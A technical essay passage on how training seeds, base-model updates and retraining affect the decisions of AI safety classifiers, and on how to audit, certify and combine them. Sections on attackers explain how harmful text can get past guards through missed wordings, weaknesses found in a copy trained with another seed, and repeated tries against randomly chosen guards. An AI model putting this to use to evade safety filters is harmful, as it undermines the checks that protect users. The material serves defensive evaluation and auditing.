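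Other measurements on BERT do show a strong effect of pretraining. Sellam and colleagues measured gender bias in systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to, and found that most of the variation came from the pretraining seed. *Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection* (Masud, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested hate speech classifiers, which are closer to guard models. The classifiers were built on five of Sellam's BERT models, each pretrained with a different seed. The base model's weights were kept fixed, and only the classification head was trained, with three seeds. Across seven datasets, the best and worst F1 scores were about 3.0 points apart on average when only the pretraining seed varied, and 1.7 points apart when only the head's seed varied. The range across five seeds tends to be wider than the range across three, but that probably explains only part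 of the difference. F1 is calculated over a whole dataset, so these gaps don't measure how often the classifiers disagree on individual texts.

Their design resembles that of the probes at Google DeepMind, which also read the activations of a frozen model. A guard such as Llama Guard, which has no new head, is trained more like the chat models but returns a label as the BERT classifiers do, so it is unclear which set of results applies better to guards.

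Chang and colleagues measured whether small chat models refuse prompts, and a separate guard that only has to flag prompts might behave differently. All of their models also come from one family and have at most 1 billion parameters, while many guards have 7 or 8 billion. Repeating the experiment at that size would take a lot of computing. They cite ten pretraining runs of a 7-billion-parameter model that each took about 15,000 hours of processor time.

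A smaller test on guards would need no new pretraining. A developer could fine-tune the three DataDecide models from one recipe into the same kind of guard, with several seeds for each model, and compare the guards' labels on each input. If guards built from different pretraining runs disagreed much more than guards built from the same run, the disagreement rates from studies with a fixed base model would understate how much a guard's decisions could change when its developer replaces the base model.

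## What testing one classifier guarantees against an attacker

An attacker trying to get harmful text past a safety classifier will look for messages it misses. A developer can gather three kinds of evidence about this risk before deployment, but each applies only to the trained model that the developer tested.

| Evidence | What it covers | After retraining with a new seed |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate on a random sample | The average over inputs like those in the sample | Test the new model on a sample |
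| Mathematical certificate | Every case within a stated region | Recompute it from the new model |
| Record of failed attacks | The attacks that testers tried | Repeat the old attacks and search for new ones |

### No misses in 3,000 inputs

Suppose a guard flags all 3,000 harmful inputs in a random sample. Its true miss rate may still be above zero, because a guard that misses very few inputs will often pass such a test. If the true rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper bound on p at 95% confidence:

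p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a classifier misses none of 3,000 harmful test inputs, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 0.1%. A classifier with a higher miss rate would pass this test less than 5% of the time. A single miss would raise the bound to 0.16%. Even at a miss rate of 0.1%, a classifier would miss 1,000 of every million harmful messages.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should change someone's beliefs. If one guard misses 0.1% of harmful inputs and another misses 0.05%, the first has a 5% chance of passing a test with 3,000 inputs and the second has a 22% chance, so a pass favours the better guard by about 4.5 to 1. With 520 inputs, the size of the AdvBench set of harmful prompts, the ratio is only 1.3 to 1.

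These calculations assume independent inputs. 3,000 rewordings of 30 requests provide much less information than 3,000 separate requests. Kaur adds two conditions that a larger sample alone cannot satisfy. The test inputs must represent those the system will receive in use, and good results must reflect a general ability, not just familiarity with the test items.

After retraining, the new run's miss rate on similar inputs will probably be close to the old one, but the old test does not bound it. The developer can test the new run on the same 3,000 inputs if they weren't used to train or choose it. Retraining until some run passes would make the test unreliable. If 20 runs each miss 0.1% of harmful inputs and the developer tests each on a fresh sample of 3,000, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

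### Inputs that an attacker selects

The 0.1% bound applies to an input picked at random from the same source as the test sample. An attacker picks inputs because the classifier misses them, so the miss rate on those inputs can be as high as 100%.

If 1,000 harmful requests can each be worded in 1,000 ways, and a guard misses 1,000 of the resulting million messages, its miss rate is 0.1%. An attacker who finds the missed wordings can get only one request through if they are all wordings of the same request, but can get every request through if each has one missed wording. The same miss rate therefore allows an attacker to succeed on anywhere from 0.1% to 100% of the requests.

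The two rates are different mathematical quantities. Let m(x) be 1 if the guard misses message x and 0 if it flags it, and let A(x) be the set of messages an attacker could send in place of x. Then

average miss rate = E[m(x)]

attacker's success rate = E[max m(x′) over all x′ in A(x)]

where E is the average over harmful messages x. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define worst-case error in this way. They point out that a few hundred or thousand random samples are often enough to estimate an average, whereas finding the exact maximum is usually infeasible. Random tests also rarely reveal very rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

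### Certificates for one set of weights

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the right label everywhere in a stated region, including untested cases. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to certify three toxicity guards they had fine-tuned from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

Their method examines only a guard's classification head, which multiplies each of the model's final activations by a weight wᵢ, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the sum to a score. Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 known toxic statements through each guard and drew a box around the resulting activations, with a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ in each dimension. The lowest sum anywhere in the box is

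z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

If the score for this sum is above the threshold, the guard flags every point in the box.

For example, suppose b is 0 and there are two activations, one between 1 and 3 and the other between 0 and 1. With weights of 2 and −1, the lowest sum is 2 − 1 = 1, which gives a score of 0.73, so the box passes at a threshold of 0.5. With weights of 1 and −2, the lowest sum is −1 and the score is 0.27, so the box fails. A new seed generally changes both the weights and the activations, so the developer has to draw a new box and repeat the calculation.

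Kezins and colleagues could not certify any of the three guards, even when they replaced the single box with several smaller ones. Each guard gave some of the known toxic statements a score of 0.07 or less. The Llama guard had caught all 100 toxic statements in an ordinary test, but zero misses in 100 is compatible with a miss rate of up to 3%.

A certificate would also have left many harmful statements uncovered. The Llama guard's box, built from 9,900 statements, contained only 23% of another 100 toxic statements. The method doesn't cover harms other than toxicity unless the developer supplies examples of them.

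The researchers also fitted a probability distribution to each guard's activations on toxic text. At the threshold that best balanced misses and false alarms, the GPT-2 guard would flag 90% of its fitted distribution, the Llama guard 80% and the BERT guard 55%. The BERT guard reached 100% at a lower threshold, but at that threshold it also flagged 59 of 100 harmless test statements. These percentages are again averages, so they don't guarantee that a guard will flag an input an attacker selects.

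Other certificates assume a limit on how much of a message the attacker can change. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) develops one for systems that classify many random selections from an input and take a vote. Suppose a message has 50 words, each selection keeps 10, and an attacker changes two words. A selection avoids both changed words with probability 40/50 × 39/49, or 64%, so the changes can affect at most 36% of the votes. If 90% of the votes were for "harmful", at least 54% still are, and the guard flags the altered message. If another run gave "harmful" only 80% of the votes, that share could fall to 44%. Both runs flag the original message, but only the first has a certificate for it. The counting argument holds for any seed, but the developer must measure the vote shares again for each message.

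This certificate would not cover an attacker who writes an entirely new message. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can create security risks.

### A record of failed attacks

In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get harmful inputs past the system. If they fail, the result shows only "the absence of attacks tried", as Kezins and colleagues put it. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal, because the defender has to show that no attack works. They want testers to design attacks for the specific defence, because standard attacks may fail for reasons a determined attacker could overcome.

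Kaur gives a formula for how much evidence of safety a failed campaign provides. Let q₁ be the chance that the campaign would succeed against an unsafe system and q₀ the chance that it would succeed against an acceptably safe one. A failure multiplies the odds that the system is acceptably safe by (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁). The table uses Kaur's illustrative values.

| Success against an unsafe system | Success against a safe system | Shift in the odds after a failure |
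|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 90% | 90% | None |

Even if an attack often succeeds elsewhere, its failure is reassuring only if it succeeds much less often against safe systems than against unsafe ones.

After retraining a classifier, testers can easily try their saved attack messages on the new run. But they developed those messages by watching how the old run responded, so the new run may withstand them and still have different weaknesses. Chang and colleagues conclude that a new pretraining run may need its own red-teaming, although the prompts that worked best on one of their chat models were still 93% as effective on a model from another run.

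### A small shift that affects only one run

D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple network in which a weakness does belong to a single run. The network receives a list of d numbers, x, and has to predict a fixed weighted sum of them. Its first layer has random weights W, which the seed determines and training never changes. Training adjusts only the second layer's weights, θ:

f(x) = θᵀσ(Wx)

Here σ replaces negative values with zero. When the network has more units than training examples, many choices of θ fit the data perfectly, and the procedure picks the one with the smallest overall size.

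D'Amour and colleagues showed theoretically that, for very large networks and datasets, two networks with independent random first layers have indistinguishable average error on ordinary inputs. They then added the same small vector to every test input, choosing it to harm one network. That network's squared error roughly tripled, while an independent network's barely rose. Simulations with inputs of 80 numbers each matched the theory.

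A simplified version with purely linear models shows how this can happen. Suppose model A's prediction is off by e_A·x, where e_A lists the errors in its 80 weights. If inputs have length √80 (about 8.9) and random directions, A's average squared error is |e_A|². Adding a vector of length s in the direction of e_A to every input raises the error to

|e_A|²(1 + s²)

With s = √2, the error triples, although the added vector is only 16% as long as a typical input. For a model B with independent errors e_B, the same vector gives

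|e_B|²(1 + s² cos²φ)

where φ is the angle between e_A and e_B. Independent directions in 80 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and cos²φ averages 1/80, so B's error rises by only about 2.5%. But B is just as vulnerable to a shift in the direction of e_B. A tester who tried only the shift found for A would wrongly conclude that B was robust.

In the random feature model, networks with equal ordinary error can provably have different error under attack, but we can't infer from this how much guards differ. The model's networks predict numbers, and a threefold rise in squared error doesn't correspond to a fixed increase in missed messages. If the original error was small, tripling it might not change any of a guard's labels. Each network also has its own random first layer, whereas guards fine-tuned from the same base model start with nearly all the same weights and so probably share more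 weaknesses. Finally, an attacker can shift the networks' numerical inputs in any direction but has to send a guard actual text.

### Keeping the seed secret

A developer might hope that keeping the training seed secret will protect a safety classifier. An attacker who has the base model, training data and code can train a copy with another seed and study it freely, but a weakness found in the copy may not exist in the deployed classifier.

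The random feature model supports this hope, but measurements on toxicity classifiers suggest the protection is small. In Gomez and colleagues' data, one run repeated an estimated 77 to 94% of another's errors. If the same held for an attacker's inputs, most that got past the copy would also get past the deployed guard. The estimate comes from ordinary test texts, and inputs tailored to the copy may carry over to the guard less often, though how much less is unknown.

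Security engineers generally assume that attackers know how a defence works, a rule known as Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may still keep a small secret, such as an encryption key. According to Carlini and colleagues, such a secret should be easy to replace, and an attacker should not be able to extract it by querying the system. A training seed is a poor secret by these standards. Replacing it requires retraining, and the new guard will probably repeat most of the old one's mistakes. An attacker also doesn't need the seed, because they can send messages to the guard and see which ones it blocks. Even a copy trained with the wrong seed may predict the real guard's decisions well, whereas a wrong encryption key is useless.

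In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose keeping several equally accurate classifiers and switching to another when someone finds an attack on the current one. The benefit is limited by how often the two classifiers disagree on the attack inputs. If the old classifier misses every attack message and the new one disagrees on 15% of them, the new one still misses 85%.

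In Hsu and colleagues' experiments with small decision trees, the trees that differed most from the attacked one tended to withstand the attack best. They could choose such trees from a large Rashomon set, whereas a developer who changes the seed gets whichever model training produces. Their experiments also included small neural networks, but no guard models.

### A random guard for each message

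An operator could instead train many guards and choose one at random for each message. Only one guard checks each message, unlike in systems that combine several guards' scores, but the attacker cannot know in advance which one. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) argues for this kind of defence by showing that some randomised classifier can outperform any fixed one.

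Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a random choice between two classifiers helps against an attacker with one try. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can fool each classifier. Let c be the share on which the attacker can fool either classifier but no single change fools both. An even random choice beats the better classifier only if c is larger than the difference between η₁ and η₂. The attacker's success rate is then

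(η₁ + η₂ − c)/2

If an attacker can fool each classifier on 40% of inputs and c is 8%, choosing between the classifiers at random lowers the attacker's success rate from 40% to 36%. The lowest possible rate is 20%, which requires that no single change fools both classifiers. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that c is hard to make large in practice because attacks on one classifier often work on another. They and another group had also broken the defence that Pinot and colleagues built.

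Picking a run at random for each query becomes a disadvantage when the attacker can try again. Suppose 10% of runs miss a particular input. If the operator deploys one fixed run, it has a 10% chance of missing the input, and resending the input doesn't change the result. If the operator picks a run at random for each try, the attacker's chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − 0.9ᵏ.

| Tries with the same input | One fixed run | A new random run each time |
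|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% |
| 20 | 10% | 88% |
| 50 | 10% | 99.5% |

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the effect with image classifiers that add random noise to an image before labelling it. Retrying raised an attacker's chance of success against a classifier that drew new noise each time, but not against one that always used the same noise.

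They also tested whether keeping the noise fixed made three such defences easier to attack in the first place. It made little difference for two of them. For the third, accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67% with one fixed noise pattern, but alternating between three patterns restored it. The randomness came from noise added during use, not from training seeds, but the same argument about repeated tries applies.

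Both policies give an attacker the same average number of successes, which is two in 20 tries with the same input. With a fixed run, there is a 10% chance that all 20 tries succeed and a 90% chance that none do, while random choice spreads the successes more evenly. A fixed run is therefore safer when a single success would cause most of the damage.

This advantage disappears if the attacker sends different inputs. If 10% of runs miss each of 20 inputs and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one input gets past a fixed run is also 88%. Under either policy, blocking a sender after three flagged messages lowers the chance of a success before the block to 27%.

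## What an audit of one trained model can establish

An auditor can examine the weights of a deployed guard or the procedure that produced them. Testing the weights shows how often that guard misses harmful messages and raises false alarms. Auditing the procedure requires retraining the guard several times to see how much its decisions depend on chance. The deployed guard comes from only one training run, so even a perfect audit of its weights cannot show how much decisions vary between runs.

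Suppose a nurse complains that a safety classifier blocked her question about overdoses, and she asks whether a classifier trained from another seed would have allowed it. An auditor cannot answer her by querying only the deployed classifier, however many queries they run.

The toy guard that looks for alarming words and requests for instructions shows why. If one run had started with weights of 4 and −4 and the other with −4 and 4, training would have brought them to 8 and 0 in the first run and 0 and 8 in the second. The message about the grandfather and the bomb would then have scored 0.98 in the first run and 0.02 in the second. An auditor who had only the first run would see a confident flag, with no sign that the second run cleared the message with equal confidence. Gomez and colleagues point out that predictive multiplicity becomes visible only when someone compares several models.

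What an auditor can find out therefore depends on access.

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can find out |
|---|---|
| The deployed guard's labels | Its error rates on a labelled sample |
| The deployed guard's scores | How many inputs lie close to the threshold |
| Several runs' labels for the same inputs | How often those runs disagree |
| The base model, training data, code and settings | How often new runs disagree, and how many reverse a given decision |

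The auditor needs a fair sample of the models that the training procedure produces. Retraining does not have to reproduce the deployed weights, and even a fixed seed may fail to do so. The formula for a test without misses applies here too. If 20 new runs all give the same decision as the deployed guard on the nurse's question, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs that would reverse the decision is 14%. With 59 such runs, the bound falls to 5%. If the developer trained ten runs and deployed the one with the best validation score, the auditor has to repeat that selection too, because it is part of the procedure.

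### A conflict ratio for each decision

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, argue that European law already gives some companies a reason to measure disagreement among equally accurate models. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and their providers to document performance, including accuracy for "specific persons", but it does not explain how to measure accuracy for one person. Frohnapfel and colleagues propose using the disagreement to do so. They argue that if half of the models would reject a job applicant and half would accept her, the models cannot make a meaningful decision in her case.

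Their method has four steps.

1. Find the most accurate model of the chosen type.
2. Train many alternatives with different settings and seeds, giving each a different random sample of the training data.
3. Keep the alternatives whose accuracy is within a margin ε of the best model's.
4. For each input, count how many of these models give each label, n₀ and n₁, and calculate the conflict ratio.

c(x) = min(n₀, n₁)/(n₀ + n₁)

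The conflict ratio runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. If 3 of 20 guards flag a message, its ratio is 0.15. Frohnapfel and colleagues describe a whole dataset by its δ-ambiguity, the share of inputs whose conflict ratio is above δ. When δ = 0, δ-ambiguity is the same as arbitrariness. With 20 models and δ = 0.1, an input counts only if at least three models disagree with the majority.

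In tests of how much conflict a set of models reveals, the variety of the models mattered more than their number. One test used artificial data in which half the points came from a region where the two labels were equally common, so the true conflict ratio was 0.5. When 10,000 decision trees were trained on the same 8,000 examples, with only the settings and the seed varied, they revealed far too little conflict. A set of 200 trees, each trained on its own random sample of 800 examples, came much closer to 0.5. In a test on data about reoffending, 500 varied trees conflicted on 48% of cases, compared with 52% for the more than 2 million nearly optimal trees found by an exhaustive search.

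In the artificial test, the best tree was 78% accurate, and trees with 68% accuracy still counted as comparable. This margin was wide enough that some of the conflict came from trees that were worse. But with a margin of two percentage points, resampling the data also revealed more conflict among small neural networks. None of the experiments used language models.

Resampling a guard's training data measures how its decisions depend on the training examples as well as on the seed. An auditor who wants the effect of the seed alone needs a separate set of models trained on identical data. A small set of models can also miss rare disagreements, and Frohnapfel and colleagues warn that a ratio of zero may only mean that the models were not varied enough.

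Reporting conflict ratios would probably be voluntary for most guard developers, because the provisions behind this proposal cover only high-risk systems. These include products such as medical devices, machinery and toys, and uses such as education, employment and access to essential services. Frohnapfel and colleagues do not discuss guards, and a filter for an ordinary chatbot or social media site does not match any of their examples. A guard might be covered as a component of a high-risk system, for instance if it filtered messages to a chatbot that screens job applicants. Even for high-risk systems, the technical standards for measuring performance were unfinished when the paper appeared.

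### Estimating consistency from a few models

The conflict ratio uses only labels, so it treats a score of 0.51 like a score of 0.99. Banerjee and colleagues propose a consistency measure that extracts more information from a small number of models by using their scores. They average the models' scores for an input x and take the distance of this average, f̄(x), from the threshold of ½. They then make many slightly altered copies of the input, v, and subtract the average amount by which each model's score changes:

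consistency = |f̄(x) − ½| − average of |fₖ(x) − fₖ(v)|

Here fₖ is the score from model k, and the average covers all models and all altered copies.

Suppose three guards give a message scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and small alterations move the scores by 0.05 on average. The mean score is 0.8, so the consistency is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. If the scores were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the mean would be 0.57 and the consistency only about 0.02. The mean score is high enough to flag the message in both cases, but another three guards would be much more likely to reverse the second decision.

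The method requires several retrained models. It also requires access to their internals, because Banerjee and colleagues alter the embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model. An auditor would also have to replace the threshold of ½ with the guard's own.

To test the measure, they fine-tuned 100 comparably accurate models for each combination of task and base model, changing only the seed. They then checked whether the consistency calculated from a small group of models predicted disagreement among all 100. It predicted disagreement better than earlier measures did, and most of the improvement came from using five models instead of one. A single model's score therefore gives some indication of how models trained with other seeds would behave, but a score calculated from several models is much more informative.

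Banerjee and colleagues also used the measure to choose which answers a person should check. On a paraphrase recognition task, about 40% of wrong answers went unchecked when the measure came from one model, 25% when it came from three, and 15% when it came from all 100. That test had only 408 sentence pairs, of which the models got about 70 wrong. The other tasks used film reviews and tables of personal data, and nobody has yet shown that the measure works as well on safety data.

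The paper also proves that an input with high consistency across all comparable models will probably have high consistency in a small group. The guarantee is weak for groups of a practical size. With ten models and the tolerance of 0.01 used in the experiments, it is uninformative unless every model's score lies within about 0.013 of the average, and models with scores that close seldom disagree. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

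### Why approval may not survive an update

An audit's results can also become outdated, because companies replace the base models that their guards depend on. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained guardrail probes on the activations of public language models and set each threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts. They then switched to a newer version of the language model without changing the probe or its threshold.

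The largest change came from replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. The false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, so at least 14% of harmless prompts received a different label. The probe also caught 79% of harmful prompts instead of 40%. Its AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, fell only from 0.917 to 0.911.

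AUROC can stay the same after an update because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that about 1% exceed a threshold of 2.33. If an update adds 1.3 to the score of every prompt, harmful or harmless, about 15% of harmless prompts exceed the same threshold, but the order of the prompts doesn't change. In the real updates, the spread of the scores often changed as well.

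Another update, from version 0.1 to 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, made a probe too lenient. The probe caught 74% of harmful prompts before the update and 37% after it, while its AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. An auditor who rechecked only AUROC would have approved the probe after both updates.

Updates varied in their effect on the false alarm rate, which at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. Eight of those ten compared a base model with a fine-tuned version of it, which is a larger change than a routine update. Shire and Kim also tested four updates from one released chat model to the next. The false alarm rate more than doubled in one, fell by about 95% in another, and changed little in the other two.

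These changes were to the base model, not the seed, and nobody retrained the probes. The results show that an approval applies to a particular combination of base model, guard and threshold.

Some of the damage is easy to repair. Shire and Kim re-set the threshold using 1,000 stored harmless prompts, which brought the average false alarm rate back to within 2% of its target in all nine comparisons where they tried it. But for the base version of Mistral-7B, the probe then caught 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40% before the update, so the operator also has to re-measure the miss rate. The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. When ten of the 1,000 were harmful prompts with high scores, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

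### Comparing published decisions

Outsiders can rarely retrain a company's guard, but they can measure disagreement if someone publishes each model's decision on each test item. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, July 2026) released these decisions for four guards and nine general-purpose language models on about 1,400 items from seven existing safety test sets. About half the items are harmful. Each item has an identifier, the correct label, and the models' decisions, most of them with confidence scores.

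An outsider can compare two models by matching their published decisions by item identifier and counting the disagreements separately for harmful and harmless items. This gives the exact disagreement rate for each group, whereas average error rates give only a range. In Hu's tests, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and another guard, ShieldGemma, missed 50.2%, so the two could disagree on anywhere from about 16% to 85% of the harmful items.

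Hu reports that the models' error rates were stable across three sampling seeds. The weights stayed the same, so the result doesn't show how retraining would affect error rates. Outsiders can use the release to compare different guards, but not different runs of one guard. A developer could publish several training runs in the same format, and outsiders could then calculate seed-to-seed disagreement without access to the weights or the training data.

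Public test items can end up in the training data, and runs disagree much less on training data than on new text. Hu notes that two of the four guards, WildGuard and Aegis, were trained on data that overlapped with the test sets of the same names. Attackers can also use the results to find a guard that often misses a particular kind of harm. An independent auditor could avoid both problems by keeping some items private and publishing only the counts.

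### Whether arbitrary flags are unfair

An audit may find that a guard blocked a post that many guards trained with other seeds would have allowed. Researchers disagree about whether blocking such a post wrongs its author.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with 173 parties, permits restrictions on speech only if the law provides for them and they are necessary for a purpose such as public order or the rights of others. Gomez and colleagues argue that a decision that depends on a random seed cannot meet this standard because it follows no rule.

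They also argue from equal treatment, because their runs conflicted more often on texts about some social groups than others. People in those groups may get weaker protection from abuse, and may also have harmless posts removed for using words that are acceptable within the group but would be offensive elsewhere.

The last argument, a procedural one, is that a person should be able to understand and challenge a decision that restricts their speech, but they cannot show that the decision depended on the seed if they see only the deployed guard. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that the Covenant directly binds only states, but argue that it still reaches companies indirectly, for example through the EU's Digital Services Act.

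Gomez and colleagues' comparison with a judge who flips a coin overstates the disagreement they found, since most runs agreed even on a typical contested text. They would reply that the randomness itself is the violation, however small its effect.

Creel and Hellman do not consider an isolated arbitrary decision wrong in itself. They are more concerned about an "algorithmic leviathan", meaning algorithms that exert excessive control over people's freedoms and access to resources. Given this concern, it matters how many services use the same guard. Suppose 10% of runs would block a certain post, and the author submits it to ten platforms. The expected number of blocks is one whether the platforms share a run or each train their own. If they all use the same run, there is a 10% chance that the author cannot publish the post on any of them. If each trains its own run independently, at least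 one will almost certainly accept the post, although there is a 65% chance that at least one will block it.

Another reply to Gomez and colleagues is that any rule has to settle borderline cases somehow, and a slightly different rule would settle some of them differently. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) partly supports this. Singh and Castillo trained 78 comparable models to predict whether people leaving prison in Catalonia would return. Two randomly chosen models agreed on 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. The disagreements were concentrated among people whose scores were close to the threshold.

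The toxicity classifiers agreed about as often, yet Gomez and colleagues call arbitrary decisions "rampant", while Singh and Castillo call the multiplicity limited. They therefore disagree less about how often classifiers differ than about what people are owed.

Singh and Castillo resolve borderline cases by giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces, because a high score can cost someone their freedom and the law traditionally resolves doubt in the defendant's favour. This policy wrongly labelled 28% of the people who did not reoffend as likely to do so, compared with 43% for single models of the same type. However, it also missed more of those who did reoffend (31% against 17%).

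The need to settle borderline cases therefore justifies having a rule, but not using the seed as that rule. An operator can give reasons for allowing doubtful jokes and blocking doubtful requests for weapons instructions, and an author can contest those reasons, but nobody can give a reason for preferring one seed to another. The appeal to borderline cases also doesn't cover the texts on which the toxicity classifiers disagreed even though every annotator agreed, because those texts weren't borderline.

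### What an audit report should state

A report on a guard model should state:

- the exact weights, base model, input format and threshold that the auditor tested
- the miss rate and false alarm rate at that threshold, with margins of error and the source of the test inputs
- how many runs the developer trained, and how they chose the one they deployed
- what differed between the runs that the auditor compared: the seed, the training data or the base model
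- pairwise disagreement on new inputs, separately for harmful and harmless ones, and arbitrariness together with the number of runs
- the operator's rule for borderline cases
- which changes, such as a new base model, require a new test

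## Combining classifiers and using their disagreement

A developer who has trained several guards can run all of them on each message and combine their outputs. This takes more computation, but the outcome depends less on any one seed. Combining guards prevents fewer errors when they often make the same ones.

### Four rules

An operator can flag a message if any guard flags it, only if all guards do, or if a majority does. The operator can also average the guards' scores and compare the average with a threshold. The table applies these rules to three invented messages, with three guards and a threshold of 0.5.

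| Scores | Any | All | Majority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 | Flag | Pass | Pass | Flag (0.57) |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | Flag | Pass | Flag | Pass (0.43) |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | Flag | Pass | Pass | Pass (0.27) |

Flagging a message when any guard flags it catches the most harmful messages but raises the most false alarms. Requiring all guards to flag it has the opposite effect, and a majority vote falls in between. Averaging the guards' scores takes confidence into account, so one guard with a score of 0.9 can outweigh two that are slightly below the threshold.

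Averaging works best if the guards' scores are on the same scale. In Garg and colleagues' detector, the seed seems to have moved many scores up or down together. A run with raised scores could push the average over the threshold for many messages. An operator can avoid this by adjusting each run's scores before averaging, so that the same threshold gives every run the same false alarm rate.

### The joint miss rate

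For a harmful message, let M₁ be 1 if guard 1 misses it and 0 otherwise, and define M₂ in the same way for guard 2. The averages of M₁ and M₂ are the miss rates p₁ and p₂, and the average of M₁M₂ is the share of harmful messages that both guards miss. The correlation between the misses, ρ, is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations:

ρ = (share both miss − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

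Solving for the share that both guards miss gives

share both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If the misses are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the chance that both guards miss a message is the product of their miss rates. ρ is 1 if the guards miss exactly the same messages, in which case the second guard catches nothing that the first one misses.

When an application flags every message that either guard flags, it misses only the harmful messages that both guards miss. If each guard misses 10% of harmful messages, the formula gives a combined miss rate of 1% + 9% × ρ, which is 1% at ρ = 0 and 6.4% at ρ = 0.6. The same formula gives the share of harmless messages that both guards flag. The table assumes that each guard falsely flags 2% of harmless messages and that false alarms have the same correlation as misses.

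| Rule | Misses, ρ = 0 | False alarms, ρ = 0 | Misses, ρ = 0.6 | False alarms, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guard alone | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| Flag if either flags | 1% | 3.96% | 6.4% | 2.78% |
| Flag if both flag | 19% | 0.04% | 13.6% | 1.22% |

Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful. If the guards' errors are unrelated, flagging every message that either guard flags catches 9 more harmful messages than one guard does and raises 194 more false alarms. At ρ = 0.6, it catches 3.6 more and raises 78 more false alarms. Both cases add about 22 false alarms per extra catch, because correlation reduces the extra catches and the extra false alarms by the same proportion. An operator can also catch more harmful messages by lowering a single guard's threshold, so a fair test of a second guard compares the two options at the same false alarm rate.

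With three guards, pairwise correlations no longer determine the result of a majority vote. If all three have miss rates of 10% and unrelated errors, the majority misses 2.8%. If every pair has a correlation of 0.6, the majority can miss anywhere from 6.4% to 13.6%. It misses 6.4% if, whenever any two guards miss a message, the third does too. It misses 13.6% if no guard ever misses a message alone. The vote then never corrects a miss, and it sometimes overrules the only guard that caught a message.

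### Voting among runs of one classifier

When two models have the same error rate e, their error correlation follows from their pairwise disagreement d:

ρ = 1 − d/(2e(1 − e))

The denominator is the expected disagreement between two models with unrelated errors. On ToxiGen, Gomez and colleagues' runs disagreed on 6.8% of texts, compared with about 28% for unrelated errors, so ρ is about 0.75. On the other three test sets, ρ is between 0.81 and 0.83. These estimates again assume that the runs were as accurate as the published reference model. They also combine misses and false alarms, and the correlation for misses alone could differ. If that correlation were also 0.75, two guards with 10% miss rates would both miss 7.75% of harmful messages.

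Voting makes decisions much steadier. On a typical contested text, a company that trains one run has about a 14% chance of getting the minority label. That chance falls to 2.2% with a majority vote of five independent runs, and to about 0.2% with eleven. Two companies that each trained eleven runs would almost always reach the same decision on such a text. But on a text that splits all possible runs evenly, the vote is equally likely to give either label, no matter how many runs take part.

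Voting has a smaller effect on accuracy. If 14% of runs were wrong on each of the 28.6% of ToxiGen texts on which runs disagreed, and the majority were always right, voting would lower the error rate by about 4 points, from 16.6% to about 12.6%, leaving three quarters of the errors. Even with the most favourable splits of votes, the gain could not exceed the pairwise disagreement of 6.8 points. Voting also makes an error more likely on any text that most runs get wrong.

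Gomez and colleagues also question whether voting deals with the arbitrariness they object to. They accept that ignoring a conflicting minority might be defensible if that minority were negligible, but one run in seven is not negligible.

### Ensembles that can abstain

In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) let the ensemble abstain when the vote is close. Their method has three steps.

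1. Train n models with different seeds and count their votes on an input.
2. Calculate how often n fair coin flips would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction.
3. If that probability is at most α, return the majority label. Otherwise, abstain.

With α = 5%, five models are too few, because even a 5–0 vote has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25%. Ten models need at least 9 votes for one label, 15 models need 12, and 20 models need 15. Adding models therefore lets the ensemble answer with a smaller share of the votes.

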